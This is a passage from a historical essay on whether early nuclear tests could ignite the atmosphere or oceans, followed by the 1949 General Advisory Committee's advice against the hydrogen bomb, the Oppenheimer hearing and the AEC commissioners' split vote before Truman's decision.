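The safety factor is the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of energy gain. It is very large at low temperatures and falls quickly as the air gets hotter. The abstract of LA-602, which Wiescher quotes, gives a value of "only about 1.6 just beyond a 10-MeV temperature" and calls this fall disquieting. At 10 MeV each nucleus gains about 1.3 million MeV per second, so a factor of 1.6 implies that it loses about 2.1 million MeV per second.

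The 60 percent margin applies to air at more than 100 billion degrees, and it already includes the pessimistic assumptions about the cross section and the energy of each reaction. For the gains to exceed the losses at that temperature, the cross section would have to be above 3.2 barns, and the physicists had good reason to think that 2 barns was too high. People who quote the 60 percent figure by itself tend to treat it as a narrow escape.

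Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, observes that LA-602 contains no estimate of the risk of catastrophe and nothing a reader could use to derive one. The safety factor only shows how wrong the inputs would have to be before the conclusion changed.

### How much air a bomb would have to heat

Even at 10 MeV, a small pocket of air would stop burning because the alpha particles from each reaction would escape and deposit their energy in the cold air outside. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller put the distance these particles travel at 57 metres, so the hot region would need at least that radius to sustain the reaction.

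A sphere of that size contains about 3 × 10³¹ nuclei and 2 × 10³² electrons. Heating it to 10 MeV would take more than 7 × 10³² MeV, and the complete fission of a kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV. A bomb would therefore have to fission about 1.5 million kilograms of material, with a yield of about 26,000 megatons, and put all the energy into the air. They thought at most 1 percent of a fission bomb's energy would be available for this in practice, which raises the requirement to 150 million kilograms, compared with the roughly one kilogram that fissioned in the Trinity bomb.

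They also considered a reaction that needs a smaller sphere. If two nitrogen nuclei turned into carbon and oxygen, the products would carry more electric charge than alpha particles and would stop within about 7 metres. A sphere of that radius holds about 540 times less air, and by the same arithmetic some 2,800 kilograms of fissioned material could heat it if no energy were lost. That is about 50 megatons, the yield of the Soviet Union's Tsar Bomba, which was tested in 1961 and remains the largest bomb ever exploded. The amount of energy required is therefore not a sufficient safeguard against this reaction. But the reaction releases only about 10.5 MeV, which raises the safety factor to about 2.7, and the bomb would still have to heat the air to 100 billion degrees.

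Konopinski, Marvin and Teller accepted that the Super might be more dangerous than a fission bomb because more of its energy might go into heating the air directly. A fission bomb turns most of its energy into radiation inside the bomb itself, but burning deuterium radiates much less because its nuclei have only one unit of charge each. According to their abstract, a bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres to reach the dangerous temperatures.

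For bombs of that size, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller relied on the inverse Compton effect, which Bethe had used against Teller's fusion designs in 1942. In air whose atoms have lost their electrons, light travels about 50 metres, or somewhat further if it is very energetic, before it hits an electron. X-rays can therefore leave a small hot region without hitting anything. In a larger region, most of the light hits hot electrons on its way out and takes energy from them, so the region loses heat faster as it grows. They calculated that this would stop a spreading reaction within a few hundred metres, a short distance compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

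### What the authors left open

LA-602 ends less confidently than it begins. Its argument about the inverse Compton effect treats the burning region as a simple wave with a flat front, and Konopinski, Marvin and Teller admitted a "distant probability" that some more complicated form of burning, which they did not describe, could sustain itself. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect nitrogen fusion to spread, and that unlimited spread was even less likely. But they wrote that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments made further work "highly desirable".

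They also warned that a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through ground shock and airborne radioactivity. Burning all the nitrogen in one cubic metre of air would release about 13 kilotons, nearly as much as the Hiroshima bomb. Burning all the nitrogen in a sphere 300 metres in radius would release about 1.5 million megatons. The argument that there would be no catastrophe therefore depended more on the reaction never starting than on it dying out.

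Others soon stated the result more firmly. The philosopher David Hawkins wrote in the laboratory's official history in 1947 that science and common sense had "assured" the impossibility of igniting the atmosphere, a line that Nautilus quotes. He added in the same passage that a "philosophic possibility of destroying the earth" remained and that nobody yet understood the great explosions of stars. Teller himself later dropped the reservations. In an account excerpted in Time's *The Work of Many Men*, he credited Konopinski with proving that a fusion reaction on Earth "could not spread under any circumstances". Bethe told Kent through an intermediary in 2000 that the analysis was definitive.

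Bethe and Teller had good grounds for their confidence, since the physics of tunnelling and radiation rules out ignition at any temperature a bomb can produce. But LA-602 alone did not establish as much as they later claimed. It tried to cover every possible temperature and every size of bomb, which was a harder task, and Konopinski, Marvin and Teller knew they needed a measured cross section for it.

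### Bridgman's objection

The best-documented challenge from outside the project came before LA-602 was finished. Percy Bridgman's letter to Bethe, which reached Groves in March 1946, concerned an underwater explosion planned for that summer. It was part of Operation Crossroads, the Navy's tests of atomic bombs against ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Bridgman was a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize later that year for his work on high pressures.

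Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. He argued that even the best minds could not imagine everything that might happen "when we push far into new territory", and that to an outsider the case for running any risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". He was less afraid of the world ending than of the public discovering how flimsy the safety argument was, turning against science and suppressing its freedom.

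A calculation like LA-602 only partly answers Bridgman. It can show that the reactions it considers will not spread, but he worried about what it might leave out. If he was right about the limits of imagination, however, his argument would count against any experiment in unfamiliar conditions, and he gave no way to tell which ones were dangerous. His complaint about how the scientists presented their case is harder to dismiss, because the people the test might have killed had no way to check the reasoning.

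Some of that reasoning became public. On 15 March 1946, two days after Los Alamos forwarded the letter to Groves, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published an article in which Bethe (1946) discussed possible chain reactions in air and water. He noted that "many thoughtful scientists" had raised the possibility of a chain reaction in water, and called the concern "very well taken", though in later life he was impatient with the subject. William Blandy, the admiral in charge of the tests, took a lighter tone. He promised the public that the bomb would not start a chain reaction in the water, blow a hole in the sea bed or destroy gravity, and said that he was not "an atomic playboy".

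Water's density was a reason to treat it separately from air. Density does not change the safety factor for bremsstrahlung, because doubling it doubles both the rate at which each nucleus collides with others and the rate at which each electron radiates as it passes nuclei. But higher density does reduce the size of the region that must be heated. Water is about 800 times denser than air, so fast particles stop in centimetres instead of tens of metres, and the mass that a bomb would need to heat falls by a factor of several hundred thousand. The assurance that no bomb was big enough is therefore much weaker for water.

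The sea is safe from ignition because it makes poor fuel. Wiescher explains that fusing ordinary hydrogen with oxygen yields little energy and has an extremely small cross section. Deuterium reacts far more readily, but only about one hydrogen atom in 6,000 is deuterium. Teller told Web of Stories that deuterium nuclei are so sparse that the shock of the explosion would scatter the energy long before a reaction could start.

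The underwater test took place on 25 July 1946 and did not ignite the sea. LA-602 is dated three weeks later. Bridgman's letter may have been one reason the physicists wrote their argument down, but there is no direct evidence of this, and no sign that the letter changed the test plans.

### The measurements at Oak Ridge

The experiments that LA-602 called for were not done until the 1950s. The AEC approved a new cyclotron, a machine that accelerates nuclei in a spiral, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and it began operating in 1952. Alexander Zucker, a young physicist who later directed the laboratory, used it to fire nitrogen nuclei at other nitrogen nuclei and count the reactions. He and his colleagues also studied oxygen, the main constituent of seawater by weight. According to Wiescher and Langanke, for security reasons nobody told the team directly why the government wanted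 the data.

The group found that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than LA-602 had assumed. Wiescher writes instead in his own paper that Zucker confirmed Teller's estimate. But he also calls the estimate crude and probably a reliable upper limit, and the measurements did confirm it as a limit. Later experiments put the cross section at about 1 barn or less, even for collisions energetic enough to overcome the barrier. Using 1 barn instead of 2 raises the lowest safety factor from 1.6 to about 3.2.

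The United States set off its first explosion of several megatons on 1 November 1952, the same year the cyclotron started up, so the measurements were probably not complete by then. The people who ordered the test probably relied on the theoretical argument, as their predecessors had at Trinity. The argument was good, but this was the second time an irreversible test had gone ahead before anyone had completed an experiment that could have checked it.

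Wiescher and Langanke write that fear of ignition persisted throughout the testing programme, and that the growth in yields reduced the estimated safety margin. But the safety factor depends on how hot the air gets, and a bomb with ten times the yield mostly heats more air, without making it ten times hotter. Larger bombs did weaken the separate argument that no weapon could heat a big enough region. The Tsar Bomba then provided some direct evidence, since its 50-megaton explosion in the open air did not ignite the atmosphere.

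Neutrons from the explosions turned nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that cosmic rays also produce, and by the 1960s its concentration in the atmosphere had doubled. Wiescher and Langanke note that LA-602 left out this reaction. The reaction could not have sustained a fire, because it uses up each neutron and releases little energy. Still, its omission slightly supports Bridgman, because the list of reactions was incomplete and one of the missing reactions had a worldwide effect.

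### Dudley's article and the replies

The question returned to public view in November 1975, when Horace Dudley, who taught radiation physics at the University of Illinois Medical Center, published "The Ultimate Catastrophe" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He described a chain reaction that would burn the nitrogen of the air and the hydrogen of the oceans and melt the planet to its core. His main request, a reasonable one, was for somebody to repeat the calculations on a modern computer.

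In his reply, Bethe rejected the odds that Dudley had taken from Buck. He also said that he shared Dudley's opposition to nuclear war, but that there were enough good reasons to oppose it without adding one that "simply is not true".

The government consulted its second weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore in California, whose director, Roger Batzel, answered on 23 December. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on "The Ultimate Catastrophe"*, declined to clear up what he called Dudley's confusion on several points of physics, including the availability of "aether energy". In a passage that Inside Science quotes, he wrote that very cautious calculations had shown it was "completely impossible" for air or sea to sustain a fusion reaction, even with bombs of unrealistically high yield.

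Dudley accepted some of the criticism and then proposed new possibilities, including a reaction between ordinary hydrogen nuclei in the ocean. Bernard Feld, the editor of the *Bulletin*, replied before Bethe could, pointing out that ordinary hydrogen behaves quite differently from deuterium. Two ordinary hydrogen nuclei can fuse only if one of the protons turns into a neutron during the instant of the collision. This is so rare that an average proton at the centre of the Sun takes billions of years to fuse, while a bomb stays hot for only a tiny fraction of a second.

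Dudley was wrong about the physics, and his critics easily showed it. But those critics were insiders. Bethe and Feld had worked on the Manhattan Project, and Batzel ran a weapons laboratory. It's also unclear whether Dudley could have read LA-602. According to *Nautilus*, the government declassified it in 1973, while Wiescher and Langanke give 1979. If the later date is right, readers of the *Bulletin* were asked to trust a calculation they were not allowed to see.

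### What it would take to ignite an ocean

Dudley seems to have got his new calculation. Two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Teller's protégé Lowell Wood, published it in the *Physical Review*, where any physicist could check it. LA-602 had examined whether a reaction would die out in the Earth's air. *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* (Weaver and Wood, 1979) instead examined what any layer of gas or liquid on a planet or star would need in order to burn over an unlimited distance.

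They distinguished two kinds of burning. In one, matter and radiation are at about the same temperature, as they would be if the radiation could not escape. In the other, the matter is much hotter than the radiation, as in the main calculation of LA-602. They worked out the conditions for each kind and found that neither the Earth's atmosphere nor its oceans could meet them "under any circumstances". This removed the qualification that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had attached to their own result, at least for a wave moving through a flat layer.

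The calculation also indicates how far the real ocean is from igniting. If seawater had twenty times as much deuterium as it does, about one atom for every 300 of hydrogen, an explosion of 20 million megatons could ignite it. That is 400,000 times the yield of the Tsar Bomba, and no weapon comes close to it. The asteroid that struck Mexico 66 million years ago and killed off most of the dinosaurs released several times as much energy, but the seas contained too little deuterium to ignite.

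## The General Advisory Committee's advice against the hydrogen bomb, October 1949

In October 1949 the government's scientific advisers considered the danger of a hydrogen bomb that worked as intended, rather than the danger of igniting the atmosphere. The Soviet Union had exploded its first atomic bomb in August. An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the explosion over the North Pacific, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. He said that his government had always taken into account the probability that other nations would develop atomic energy (Truman Library, 1949).

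At the end of the war, most American atomic scientists estimated that the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build an atomic bomb. The first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after Trinity. According to York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, most officials were still astonished, because they had forgotten the estimate or never heard it, and thought of the Soviet Union as technically backward. Even Los Alamos had assumed that the first Soviet test would not come until 1952.

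### The campaign for a "quantum jump"

Lewis Strauss, one of the AEC's five commissioners, wrote to his colleagues on 5 October that it was time for a "quantum jump". He wanted an intensive effort on the Super, if necessary as large as the one that had produced the first atomic bomb. He took the memorandum to Senator McMahon and sent it to the head of the National Security Council staff, who passed it to Truman.

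At Berkeley, the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez and the chemist Wendell Latimer had independently reached the same conclusion. Lawrence had sat on the scientific panel that turned against the Super in September 1945. He and Alvarez went to Los Alamos on 7 October to meet Teller and others, and left believing that the bomb had a good chance of working if there was plenty of tritium, a heavy, radioactive form of hydrogen. Three days later they told McMahon that the Soviet Union might be ahead, and that for the first time they feared America could lose a war.

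They had little evidence for this. According to a memorandum of the conversation cited by Galison and Bernstein, Lawrence and Alvarez pointed out that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza was a leading expert on the light elements. They also reasoned that the Soviet Union would struggle to match America in fission bombs and so had every incentive to try fusion. This was a plausible guess about Soviet motives, but not evidence of what Soviet scientists were doing. John Manley, the associate director of Los Alamos, admitted that the Americans knew almost nothing about the Soviet effort. He took this as a reason to work as fast as possible, though he later sided with the Super's opponents.

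Teller argued for the Super inside the laboratory. In an open letter of 13 October, he wrote that if the Soviet Union demonstrated a Super first, "our situation will be hopeless."

### The meeting in Washington

The AEC asked the GAC whether it should concentrate on fission bombs or pursue the Super. It also asked whether the United States would use such a weapon if it had one, and whether one Super would be worth two, five or fifty existing bombs. Eight of the nine members met in Washington from 28 to 30 October.

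| Member | Background | Position on the Super |
|---|---|---|
| J. Robert Oppenheimer (chair) | Physicist, wartime director of Los Alamos | Renounce it unconditionally |
| James Conant | Chemist, president of Harvard | Renounce it unconditionally |
| Lee DuBridge | Physicist, president of Caltech | Renounce it unconditionally |
| Cyril Smith | Metallurgist | Renounce it unconditionally |
| Hartley Rowe | Engineer, United Fruit executive | Renounce it unconditionally |
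| Oliver Buckley | Physicist, director of Bell Laboratories | Renounce it unconditionally |
| Enrico Fermi | Physicist, builder of the first reactor | Renounce it if the Soviet Union will too |
| Isidor Rabi | Physicist | Renounce it if the Soviet Union will too |
| Glenn Seaborg | Chemist, University of California | Absent in Sweden |

On the Friday they heard George Kennan on the Soviet Union and Bethe on the technical obstacles. Bethe had been considering joining Teller's project but decided against it around this time, after he and the physicist Victor Weisskopf agreed that a world that had fought a war with hydrogen bombs would not be worth preserving. Serber, speaking for Lawrence, kept to Lawrence's plan for a new reactor. According to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history, he was pleased not to have to discuss the Super, because he thought the design of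 the time would never work.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff met with the committee on Saturday morning. Their chairman, General Omar Bradley, said that the main advantage of the Super would be psychological. The military men were unsure whether the United States would respond to a Soviet move into Europe with an atomic attack if doing so would bring Soviet bombs down on London.

Teller is not among the recorded witnesses. Alvarez, uninvited, stood at the entrance of the AEC building and watched the participants come and go. The GAC members knew the enthusiasts' arguments, but they decided without questioning a scientist who supported the weapon. This was a weakness in their procedure, much as it was a weakness before Trinity that nobody argued the case for danger.

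Several members changed their minds over the weekend. On 21 October Oppenheimer had written to Conant that it would be "folly" to oppose exploring the Super, though he feared the country would come to see it as the way to save itself. On Saturday afternoon, according to the diary of David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, Conant was flatly against the bomb on moral grounds. Fermi thought one had to explore it and could decide later whether to use it. Rabi completely disagreed with Conant. Buckley saw no moral difference between one explosion and a larger one, and Conant answered that there were grades of morality.

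By Sunday all eight opposed an all-out effort. Lilienthal believed that without Conant the committee might well have favoured the Super, and Oppenheimer later said that going along with Conant had been a mistake. Conant's forcefulness therefore contributed a good deal to the agreement, which makes it weaker evidence than eight separate judgements would have been.

### The Super as physicists understood it in 1949

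In the design, a fission bomb would heat a mixture of deuterium and tritium, which ignites more easily than deuterium alone. The burning mixture would then ignite a large mass of pure deuterium. Los Alamos had added the tritium in 1944, when it became clear that deuterium would lose heat to radiation too quickly to ignite by itself.

The Super needed tritium, which hardly exists in nature. Reactors have to make it, using neutrons that could otherwise turn uranium into plutonium for fission bombs. Making tritium for a Super would therefore leave the country with fewer fission bombs, even before anyone knew that the Super would work.

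A conference at Los Alamos in April 1946, which Teller attended, had concluded that a Super could probably be built. Very little work on it followed. Teller later counted three senior physicists who worked on the Super between 1947 and 1949, for eight months, two months and one month.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) told the AEC that only an actual test would add much to confidence in a design. Only a fission explosion could produce the heat needed to ignite the fuel, so engineers could not test ignition in a laboratory. Theory couldn't settle the question either, because the explosion would be lopsided and the conditions extremely unfamiliar. If a test failed, the designers would not know whether a better model might succeed, and it could take many tests to show that no model would. The committee nevertheless gave "an imaginative and concerted attack" on the problem a better than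 even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

Advocates of the Super read this as discouragement. McMahon gave the fullest reply to the committee in *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, a letter of November 1949. He suspected an attempt to dampen the sense of urgency and said that intensive work might succeed by early 1952. Four days later, Strauss (1949) suggested about two years in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*. People who were more enthusiastic about the weapon gave shorter estimates.

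The first American explosion of several megatons came on 1 November 1952, three years after the meeting and well within the five years the committee had forecast. York argues that, given what anyone knew in 1949, the forecast could hardly have been more positive. It fits poorly with the later suggestion by Oppenheimer's critics that he exaggerated the difficulties for moral reasons. But the forecast came true through an arrangement nobody had foreseen, which Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam invented in 1951. It let a small fission explosion ignite a fusion explosion of any size.

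### More fission bombs

In the first part of the report, the committee asked for more nuclear weapons. All eight members thought that the country might be making too little fissionable material, and they wanted the AEC to study new plants without ruling any out as too expensive. They asked for more work on tactical weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. They also backed the booster, a fission bomb containing a little deuterium and tritium, which fuse and release neutrons that make the fission more efficient.

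These men did not oppose nuclear weapons in general or research on fusion. Conant hoped that ground forces and tactical bombs would defend Europe, and feared that the Super would look like a substitute for them. Lilienthal thought tactical weapons would make the indiscriminate bombing of civilians less likely.

The committee also recommended a reactor that could supply tritium for boosters or, in principle, for Supers. The majority asked the AEC and its contractors to understand that the reactor was not a step towards the Super, but it would have made one quicker to develop.

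All eight hoped the world could avoid developing the Super, were reluctant for the United States to take the initiative, and thought an all-out effort to develop it would be wrong "at the present moment". They also asked the government to declassify enough information for a public statement about the bomb, without revealing how it might be ignited or what tritium was for. They disagreed about how binding a commitment not to develop the bomb should be, and set out their reasons in two annexes.

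### The majority's case for never building it

Conant wrote the majority annex and five others signed it. They believed that "a super bomb should never be produced" and that its dangers to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage.

They thought the advantage small because a bigger bomb wastes much of its energy. The area an explosion destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys only 100 times the area, and much of that area may lie outside the target. In December, DuBridge estimated that about thirty fission bombs could do the work of one Super against any realistic target. Each Super would use the fissionable material of four fission bombs, and the reactor time needed for its tritium could have produced four more. After allowing for further costs, he estimated that the Super would be only two or three times cheaper per square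 mile destroyed.

McMahon conceded that Moscow covered only about 120 square miles and Leningrad 110. By his own figures, fewer than twenty ordinary atomic bombs could have destroyed either. But he listed other targets, such as fleets, armies in the field and groups of airstrips, and noted that a Super could miss by ten miles and still destroy its target. Strauss also thought it might stop an invading army. These were serious replies, but Robert LeBaron, who chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee with the AEC, admitted in November that military analysts had not thought deeply about how they would use a Super.

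The majority's second premise was that the bomb's explosive power was limited only by what its carrier could hold. An aircraft might limit it to a few hundred times the power of a fission weapon, but a ship or submarine would not. A weapon of that size could not be confined to military targets, and the majority warned that it might become "a weapon of genocide".

McMahon saw no moral difference between one large explosion and many small ones that destroyed the same area. He also accused the committee of contradicting itself. He argued that if the Super did no more than existing bombs, there was no reason to single it out, and if it did far more, it must have military value. The first objection is strong, and Buckley had made much the same point on Saturday before he signed the annex. DuBridge answered that a country need not consider the atomic bomb moral to see that a great step towards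 weapons of terror would leave it worse off.

The charge of contradiction is weaker. The size of the enemy's targets limits a weapon's military value, but not the harm it can do to everyone else. The majority could therefore consistently hold that a bomb was too big to be militarily useful and also big enough to threaten humanity.

One of their fears, that the radioactivity from a few Supers might have global effects, weakened within weeks. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), which went to Truman on 9 November, mentioned the possibility that about ten bombs would pollute the atmosphere dangerously. By 25 November Strauss could report that newer studies put the number at many hundreds.

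### What if the Soviet Union built one anyway?

The majority was not sure that the Soviet Union would have a Super within a decade. They argued that if the Soviets did build one and use it, the United States could retaliate with comparable effect using its stock of fission bombs. An American Super would therefore add little deterrence.

Strauss thought it unwise to give up a weapon that an enemy could reasonably be expected to possess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called sole Soviet possession "intolerable". McMahon argued more specifically that an attacker with half a dozen Supers could use them on the largest industrial areas and send hundreds of fission bombs against the opponent's air bases, which might leave the opponent little to retaliate with. This is the best military argument against the majority, because a stockpile deters only if it survives the first attack. But the scenario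 required hundreds of fission bombs as well as the Supers, and the Soviet Union had only just tested its first fission bomb. Looking back in the 1970s, York agreed with the committee that the American stockpile would have been enough.

The dispute was also about fear. Gordon Dean, another AEC commissioner, thought giving the Soviet Union a potential monopoly might shake Western Europe's confidence. DuBridge replied that Americans had not lost their "psychological balance" after the Soviet test, and that the atomic bomb had never made the Soviet Union give in to American demands. His first point was weaker than his second, because Washington had been alarmed throughout the autumn of 1949 and the demand for the Super was a product of that alarm.

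Finally, the majority argued that by refusing to build the bomb, the United States could set some limits by example on "the totality of war" and give mankind hope. Secretary of State Dean Acheson heard this argument from Oppenheimer in person and afterwards asked an associate how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. Bundy, who thought Truman decided correctly on the evidence he had, observed in The New York Review of Books that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons for expecting Soviet restraint.

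Strauss doubted that "a government of atheists" would give up a weapon on moral grounds. Religion was irrelevant, since Christian governments had bombed cities in the Second World War. He argued more convincingly that the Kremlin would not believe a public renunciation, and that if the United States changed its mind during a crisis, the reversal might look like a declaration of hostile intent. Teller had argued in 1945 that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, Americans could delay it by some years but could not prevent it.

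These replies are convincing against the claim Alvarez remembered Oppenheimer making over lunch on the Saturday, that the Soviet Union would build the bomb if, and only if, America did. The majority annex is more cautious. It accepts that the Soviet Union might build the bomb regardless, and relies on America's stockpile of fission bombs in that case. Doubts about Soviet good faith could not refute that position, because Acheson needed to show that the stockpile was insufficient.

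The committee's advice departed from its earlier position. It had supported slow work on the Super since early 1947, and the AEC's existing programme might have produced a bomb by about 1958. McMahon asked why the Soviet test was a reason to stop. The members could have answered that a crash programme would commit the country to a weapon in a way that low-priority research did not. But as Galison and Bernstein point out, they never explained why their advice had changed.

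### Fermi and Rabi's joint pledge

Fermi and Rabi used harsher moral language than the majority but reached a more flexible conclusion. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", because its destructiveness had no limit and so even the knowledge of how to build it endangered humanity. They added that no ethical principle that recognizes a person's individuality and dignity could justify using it, even against residents of an enemy country.

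They wanted the President to say publicly that starting such a programme was wrong, and to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop these weapons. The pledge would not need inspectors, because anybody developing a Super would have to test it, and instruments outside the country would very probably detect the explosion. If someone cheated, the United States would still have its atomic bombs.

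This proposal did not depend on Soviet goodwill as the force of example did, so Acheson's objection does not refute it. McMahon attacked it as "a mere paper pledge". He had heard that distant instruments would not detect the tritium and deuterium from a test, though he accepted that the blast of a full-sized Super would almost certainly be noticed. He also saw little use in learning that the Soviet Union nearly had the bomb if America was too far behind to catch up. The AEC's commissioners disagreed about whether to build the Super, but all believed that they could detect a first Soviet test. Bundy later saw the proposal as a possible basis for a test ban.

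Fermi and Rabi did not say what should happen if the Soviet Union refused. Hewlett and Duncan presume that they would then have reluctantly favoured building the bomb. That would fit poorly with the rest of the annex. If the Super was evil in any light, a Soviet refusal would not make it less so, and if fission bombs were enough to retaliate with, a Soviet Super would not make an American one necessary. The most natural explanation is that Fermi and Rabi did not entirely trust the fission stockpile to be enough, or did not expect the public to trust it.

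### Whether the advisers exceeded their role

By law, the committee advised the AEC on scientific and technical matters. Time's *The Atom*, a hostile account of the affair, objected that the committee's ethical case against the bomb was not a scientific argument. That is true, but the AEC had asked the committee whether the nation would use the weapon and what its military value would be. The committee could not answer the first question by calculation.

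The members kept their opinions fairly separate from the physics. Oppenheimer explained in his covering letter that the annexes were attached to the report but not part of it. A reader could reject every moral claim in them and still use the technical estimate. The separation was imperfect, because the committee wrote in the technical section that using the Super would take the policy of "exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had. This followed from the area of damage, but the wording also expressed a moral judgment.

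Strauss wanted the AEC to advise only on feasibility, cost and timing, and to leave strategy and diplomacy to the Departments of Defense and State. He then gave Truman his own views on strategy and diplomacy. His fellow commissioners told the President openly that their role in this case should be "more than that of experts". One of them, the physicist Henry Smyth, added that he was keenly aware that he had no special competence in such questions.

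Smyth's modesty seems about right for the committee too. Its members had good reason to raise the moral questions, because they knew more than almost anyone about what the bomb might do, and secrecy kept clergy, voters and most of Congress from raising them. But this knowledge didn't make them authorities on how Stalin or world opinion would respond, and they stated their views on world opinion more confidently than their evidence justified.

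The committee's members did little to defend their advice. They agreed to let the Atomic Energy Commission decide how to use their report, and most went home. Rabi later regretted this and accused the scientists who favored the bomb of breaking the rules by lobbying. Three of the five commissioners came out against the bomb in November, but in January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to proceed.

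### The security hearing of 1954

When Oppenheimer's secretary saw the report in 1949, she was surprised that it did not match his earlier view and predicted that it would get him into a lot of trouble. In December 1953 the AEC, which Strauss by then chaired, suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. A four-week closed hearing followed in April and May 1954, according to the Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*.

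Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reprints part of the cross-examination. Oppenheimer had suggested that the committee opposed only a rushed commitment made without further study of the alternatives. Roger Robb, the AEC's counsel, read him the line that a super bomb should never be produced and asked whether that opposed only a crash programme. "No," Oppenheimer answered. "It opposed the program."

He also testified that the committee had told the commissioners its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent, but in the report he had written that the majority wanted "an unqualified commitment". Some evidence supports his account. The majority also wrote that mankind would be better off without a demonstration of the weapon "until the present climate of world opinion changes", and on 7 November 1949 the commissioners asked whether a decision against the Super would be irrevocable. Still,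 his testimony made the advice sound milder than it had been.

Robb did more damage with Seaborg's letter. Oppenheimer had testified that he did not know Seaborg's view before the meeting. Robb then produced a letter of 14 October 1949 in which Seaborg told Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of a great effort on the Super but had been "unable to come to the conclusion that we should not" make one. Oppenheimer said he did not remember the letter and conceded that his earlier testimony was untrue. It is unclear whether he had shown it to the committee. The letter was so tentative that it probably would not have changed the committee's advice, but it meant that eight members had agreed and Seaborg, the ninth, had leaned the other way.

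The AEC revoked Oppenheimer's clearance on 29 June 1954, about a day before it was due to expire, according to the Nuclear Museum. The commissioners in the majority cited defects in his character and his associations with Communists, and said they were not punishing him for his opinions on the hydrogen bomb. Yet his questioners had spent hours on those opinions, and any scientist who later gave the government unwelcome advice had reason to remember the hearing. Secretary of Energy Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision in December 2022, 55 years after his death.

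## Truman's decision to proceed, January 1950

The General Advisory Committee sent its report to the five commissioners of the Atomic Energy Commission, who had asked for it. In a memorandum to Truman dated 9 November 1949, the commissioners explained that they usually decided about new types of weapon themselves, after consulting the Department of Defense, but that the hydrogen bomb's destructive power made it their duty to bring the question to him.

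According to Hewlett and Duncan, Lilienthal later reminded Acheson that nobody would have considered the fundamental issues if the AEC had supported the hydrogen bomb in November 1949.

### Three votes to two

The commissioners first compared their views on 3 November. Lilienthal proposed renouncing the Super outright, and Smyth largely agreed with him. Dean, to Lilienthal's surprise, firmly opposed this. Sumner Pike was undecided. Strauss, who had started the campaign for the bomb a month earlier, pointed out that the AEC did not even know whether the armed services wanted it.

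Four days later several members of the GAC came back to Washington to explain their advice. The meeting went badly. Dean got the impression that its real purpose was to persuade him, and he left annoyed. By 9 November, when Lilienthal took the commissioners' memorandum to the White House, they had given up trying to agree and used it to set out their differences.

| Commissioner | Recommendation | Main reason |
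|---|---|---|
| David Lilienthal (chair) | Do not develop the Super now, and say so publicly | The world would think America had resigned itself to war |
| Henry Smyth | The same, with an offer of new talks on international control | The military advantage was doubtful, and America's standing would suffer |
| Sumner Pike | Do not develop it now, and say so publicly | Gave no separate statement in the memorandum |
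| Gordon Dean | Approach Moscow in secret; if that fails and the Defense Department agrees, go ahead | Renunciation would hand the Soviet Union a potential monopoly |
| Lewis Strauss | The same as Dean | Wanted the State and Defense Departments' views before advising Truman |

The three-to-two vote was less decisive than it appears. The majority opposed development only "at this time", and Smyth wanted an early review if negotiations failed. Pike later told Congress that his indecision had led him to side with Smyth. Dean and Strauss, the minority, did not initially recommend starting at once. Strauss did so on 25 November, when he urged Truman to give the bomb the highest priority, subject to the judgement of the State and Defense Departments.

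All five commissioners accepted the same technical premises. They thought a Super would be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, that it would probably take at least three years to develop, and that the Soviet Union could probably build one in about the same time. Some of the premises were awkward for the bomb's supporters. The memorandum estimated that by 1956 Supers might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy in retaliation. And because a ship could carry a much larger bomb than an aircraft could, the new weapon might leave the United States more vulnerable than the Soviet Union.

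Another premise was that about ten Supers might dangerously pollute the atmosphere. This was the closest the debate came to the ignition question, since it concerned a physical danger to everyone that scientists could estimate. Carroll Wilson, the AEC's general manager, had asked on 3 November whether the bombs would put too much radioactive carbon-14 into the air, and he thought the staff could look into it without delaying a policy decision. The commissioners hoped for a tentative answer soon, but made their recommendations without one.

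Two weeks later, Strauss passed on an estimate of many hundreds of bombs instead of ten. This was reassuring about a first test or a small stockpile, but less so about a long arms race, which the commissioners expected the Super to intensify. Paul Fine of the AEC's staff summarised the likely radioactivity in a study that December, but radioactivity is not among the main points of the paper that the State Department prepared for the final decision.

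The commissioners also agreed that public discussion of the Super was "inescapable", "necessary" and "desirable". They expected it to start soon whatever Truman did, because McMahon planned to call his committee together within weeks. They wanted Truman to give the country the essential facts first. McMahon, who disagreed with most of them about the bomb, also urged Truman to take the question to the public, but Truman kept it secret.

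### The lobbying of the President

The bomb's advocates wrote to Truman directly. On the day Truman received the AEC's memorandum, the physicist Karl Compton, Arthur Compton's brother, wrote to him that without an international agreement the country had no choice but to proceed. In a 5,000-word letter of 21 November, written with his aide William Borden, McMahon warned that if the Soviet Union got the Super first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

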